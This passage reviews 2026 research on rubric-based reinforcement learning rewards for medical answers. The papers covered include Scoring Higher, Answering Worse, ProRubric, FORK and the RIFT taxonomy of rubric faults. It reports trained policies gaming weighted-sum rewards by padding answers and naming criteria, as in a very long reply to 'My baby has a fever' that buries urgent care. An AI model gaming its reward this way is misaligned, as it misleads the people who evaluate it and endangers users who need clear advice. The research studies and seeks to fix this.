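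*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a larger fall in quality with a different model, Qwen3-4B. The researchers trained it on medical prompts and rubrics from the same collection, RubricHub, with the usual weighted sum as the reward. They measured the result with two HealthBench scores. Rubric coverage is the ordinary score, based on the criteria for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the consensus criteria, which assess whether a reply gets the main decision right for the user, such as whether it refers an emergency clearly.

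Averaged over three training runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1 while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Physicians wrote the criteria for both measures, so the conflict isn't simply between doctors and a machine-written rubric. The usual HealthBench score alone would have shown an improvement.

One test prompt was only "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters, or roughly 1,800 words. The judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, marked the reply as failing both consensus criteria for the case. The first requires a reply to recommend care with enough urgency, without being alarmist or burying the referral in text. The second requires it to ask for the missing details or explain what to do in each likely situation. Another of the policy's replies ran for 2,165 characters before advising a call to 911.

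The incentive for such replies was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and measured how the reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a rubric item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and adding relevant but unrequested information raised it by 22.7. Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by only 0.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they reworded an answer without altering its meaning.

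### Ruling out other causes

Length, the judge or the lack of a KL penalty could also explain the fall in appropriateness, so the researchers varied each. The table shows the effects of some changes to the training.

| Training with the weighted sum | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Standard | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
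| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Critical criteria worth three times as much | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Shortening the answers by 42% restored little of the lost appropriateness. The paper concludes that length did not cause the loss, but the shortened answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length could still be a cause. A stronger KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but also prevented most of the gain in coverage.

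Appropriateness scores fell with either judge, but by different amounts. They fell from 33.7 to 14.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna, and from 78.0 to 69.8 with a judge from the same family as the one used in training. In pairwise comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 93.6%.

### Scoring criteria in groups

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the weighted sum, because a policy can make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting several easy ones. Its remedy, ProRubric, divides the criteria into two to five groups, and a group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. This is called conjunctive aggregation. If $q_i$ is 1 when an answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, the reward is

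$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

where $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $\tilde w_k$ is their total weight.

In the four-criterion fever rubric, both answers scored 0.60 under the weighted sum. Suppose the criteria are instead put into two groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Urgent care and the baby's age form one group, worth 15 points, and fluids and taking the temperature form the other, worth 10. Answer A gives the urgent warning and asks the age, so it earns 15 of the 25 points and still scores 0.60. Answer B asks the age but omits the warning, so it earns only the second group's 10 points and scores 0.40.

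Grouping can also weaken the incentive to give the warning. Under the weighted sum, adding the warning always raises the score by 0.40. With groups, the warning adds 0.60 if the answer also includes the question about age, and adds nothing if it doesn't. If the policy includes that question in half of its answers, regardless of whether it gives the warning, the average gain is only 0.30. Grouping gives the larger incentive only when more than two thirds of the answers include the question.

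ProRubric also rewrites each group as a short description that ends with a condition under which the answer gets no points for that group, such as delaying urgent care. With this reward, adding an unnecessary test to the untrained model's answers lowered their scores by 5.8 points instead of raising them by 0.3, and naming an item raised them by 2.2 points instead of 7.3. But deleting the key advice still lowered scores by only 2.2 points, probably in part because many answers had already failed the group containing that advice and had no points there to lose.

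### Recovery, but only part of the way

The table compares ProRubric with other ways of scoring the same medical rubrics.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
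| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 | 9,600 |
| ProRubric with a KL penalty of 0.01 | 48.0 | 30.5 | 4,900 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over the weighted sum without losing coverage. In the feverish baby case, the policy trained with it wrote 5,277 characters and met both consensus criteria. But its average appropriateness score of 36.8 was still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The paper attributes this to the reward still adding up the scores of different groups, so that adding more material still raises the reward. It also describes the untrained model's answers as conservative, meaning they do well on appropriateness but meet few of the other criteria.

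The single-group version casts doubt on the first explanation, because its answers were almost as long and no more appropriate even though it has no separate group scores to add up. Strict grouping isn't essential either, since asking the judge for one overall score and giving partial credit within each group both worked as well as ProRubric.

ProRubric with a modest KL penalty may be the best compromise in the table. It kept nearly half of ProRubric's coverage gain and lost only 6 points of appropriateness compared with the untrained model. With the weighted sum, the same penalty left appropriateness at 27.9.

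The rubrics were also useful without reinforcement learning. The researchers used a rubric to score six attempts at each answer, then fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring ones. Appropriateness rose to 66.3 and the HealthBench score rose to 35.1, slightly above ProRubric's HealthBench score. However, the model's score on MedQA, the medical exam test, fell from 65.2% to 59.5%.

### Missing criteria or additive scoring?

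Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that answers got worse because the rubrics were missing criteria. A rubric can list the facts an answer should contain, but nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, ramble or overstate its case. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the way criteria are added together is enough to cause much of the decline, even if the criteria don't change.

The second paper's experiments directly support each explanation. Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of lost appropriateness. Keeping the weighted sum but adding one criterion, which required the answer to be direct, stay within scope and suit the user, recovered 8.2. Using ProRubric and the extra criterion together brought the score to 43.1. The extra criterion closely resembles the consensus criteria used in the test, so its gain may overstate how much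 it improved the answers.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, provide further evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same medical prompts as Mahmoud and colleagues, with a reward called FORK that also considers what the answer could have left out. A model splits the answer into sentences and decides which are both necessary and correct. Precision, $P$, is the share of sentences that pass. The reward combines it with rubric coverage, $R$:

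$$r=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If a 20-sentence answer covers the whole rubric but only five of its sentences are necessary and correct, its precision is 0.25 and its reward is 0.40. A six-sentence answer that covers 80% of the rubric and has five necessary and correct sentences gets a reward of 0.82. In the table, GPT-5.4 compares each trained policy with the untrained model and does not use a rubric.

| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate against untrained model | Average length (characters) |
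|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | | 2,432 |
| Weighted sum | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Weighted sum with two general criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference | 27.5 | 47.5 | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 68.0% | 3,533 |

The two general criteria required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct. They made little difference, probably because they were only two items on a long list. Precision in FORK measures much the same qualities, but it counts as much as the rest of the rubric combined. On HealthBench conversations, FORK's win rate was 74.1%, compared with 7.1% for the weighted sum.

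Ryu and colleagues also tried a plain average of precision and coverage. Precision was even higher, at 55.3, but coverage fell to 26.2. So adding scores doesn't necessarily lead to padding if padding lowers the score enough. Along with ProRubric's result for a single group, this suggests that the missing penalty for padding and errors is the larger cause, and that the weighted sum makes the problem worse. This judgement is tentative because the experiments used different models and measures.

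FORK counts a sentence as necessary only if it helps to meet the rubric, so medical advice could get a lower reward for including a correct warning that the rubric's author forgot.

### Nine ways a rubric can fail

A developer could also check the rubrics for faults before training. Aich and colleagues classify these faults in a taxonomy called RIFT. A criterion may use subjective words, require a fact-check without supplying the facts, or combine several requirements. A rubric may omit something important, ask for things unrelated to the task, reject valid alternatives, or count the same thing twice. It may also be easy to satisfy without doing the task well, or have weights that don't match the importance of its criteria.

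*RIFT*, by Qi, Dickens and colleagues, contains an earlier version of the taxonomy, which lists eight rubric faults. Pairs of human annotators agreed 87% of the time when they used it to label rubrics. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) applies the taxonomy to medical benchmarks. Its list of faults includes "low signal", which means giving nearly equal scores to answers of very different quality, as the weighted sum did with the two fever answers.

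RIFT is consistent with both explanations of why answers got worse, and it counts omitted criteria as a fault in rubrics. Aich and colleagues also found that, across 60 expert-written rubrics, an answer that failed one core criterion could still keep 95% of the score on average. A weighted sum can therefore penalise a serious omission only slightly.

RIFT counts combining several requirements in one criterion as a fault, and the most common judge error in Mahmoud and colleagues' study was accepting answers that met only some of a criterion's requirements. ProRubric asks the judge for one verdict on a whole group of criteria, so a weak judge might often give credit for a group that is only partly met. A developer could reduce this risk by having the judge check each criterion separately and a program combine the verdicts.

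*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the policy can't rely on a fixed template. But if all the criteria have equal weight, the average reward over many selections is the same as with the full rubric. An answer padded to meet every criterion would still earn the highest reward, so dropout alone doesn't penalize padding.

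Nobody has yet shown which of the rubric faults described in RIFT do the most harm in training. Aich and colleagues suggest training some policies on sound rubrics and others on deliberately damaged ones, then comparing the results, but didn't run that experiment.

### No clinician compared the answers

All these experiments used language models to judge whether the trained policies' answers had improved. On the consensus criteria, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians almost as well as physicians agree with each other (balanced F1 of 0.62 versus 0.65), but the gap is wider on the criteria for complex responses (0.45 versus 0.57). The wider gap is particularly concerning when the trained answers run to thousands of words.

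Model judges can also disagree sharply about long answers. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared science answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1.2% of decided pairs, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred it in 90.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have rewarded the longer answers' completeness more than it penalized their length. In medicine, the two judges agreed on which model was better, but nobody knows whether patients or doctors would agree with them.

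The policies were also small. Most had 4 to 8 billion parameters, and only the study of judge errors tested policies with up to 32 billion. A larger policy might include more useful detail and fewer false claims in a long answer, or it might be better at finding what the judge wrongly rewards.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from trained and untrained models using 500 pairs. Human comparisons would be practical at that scale, since a physician spending five minutes on each pair could read them all in about 42 hours.
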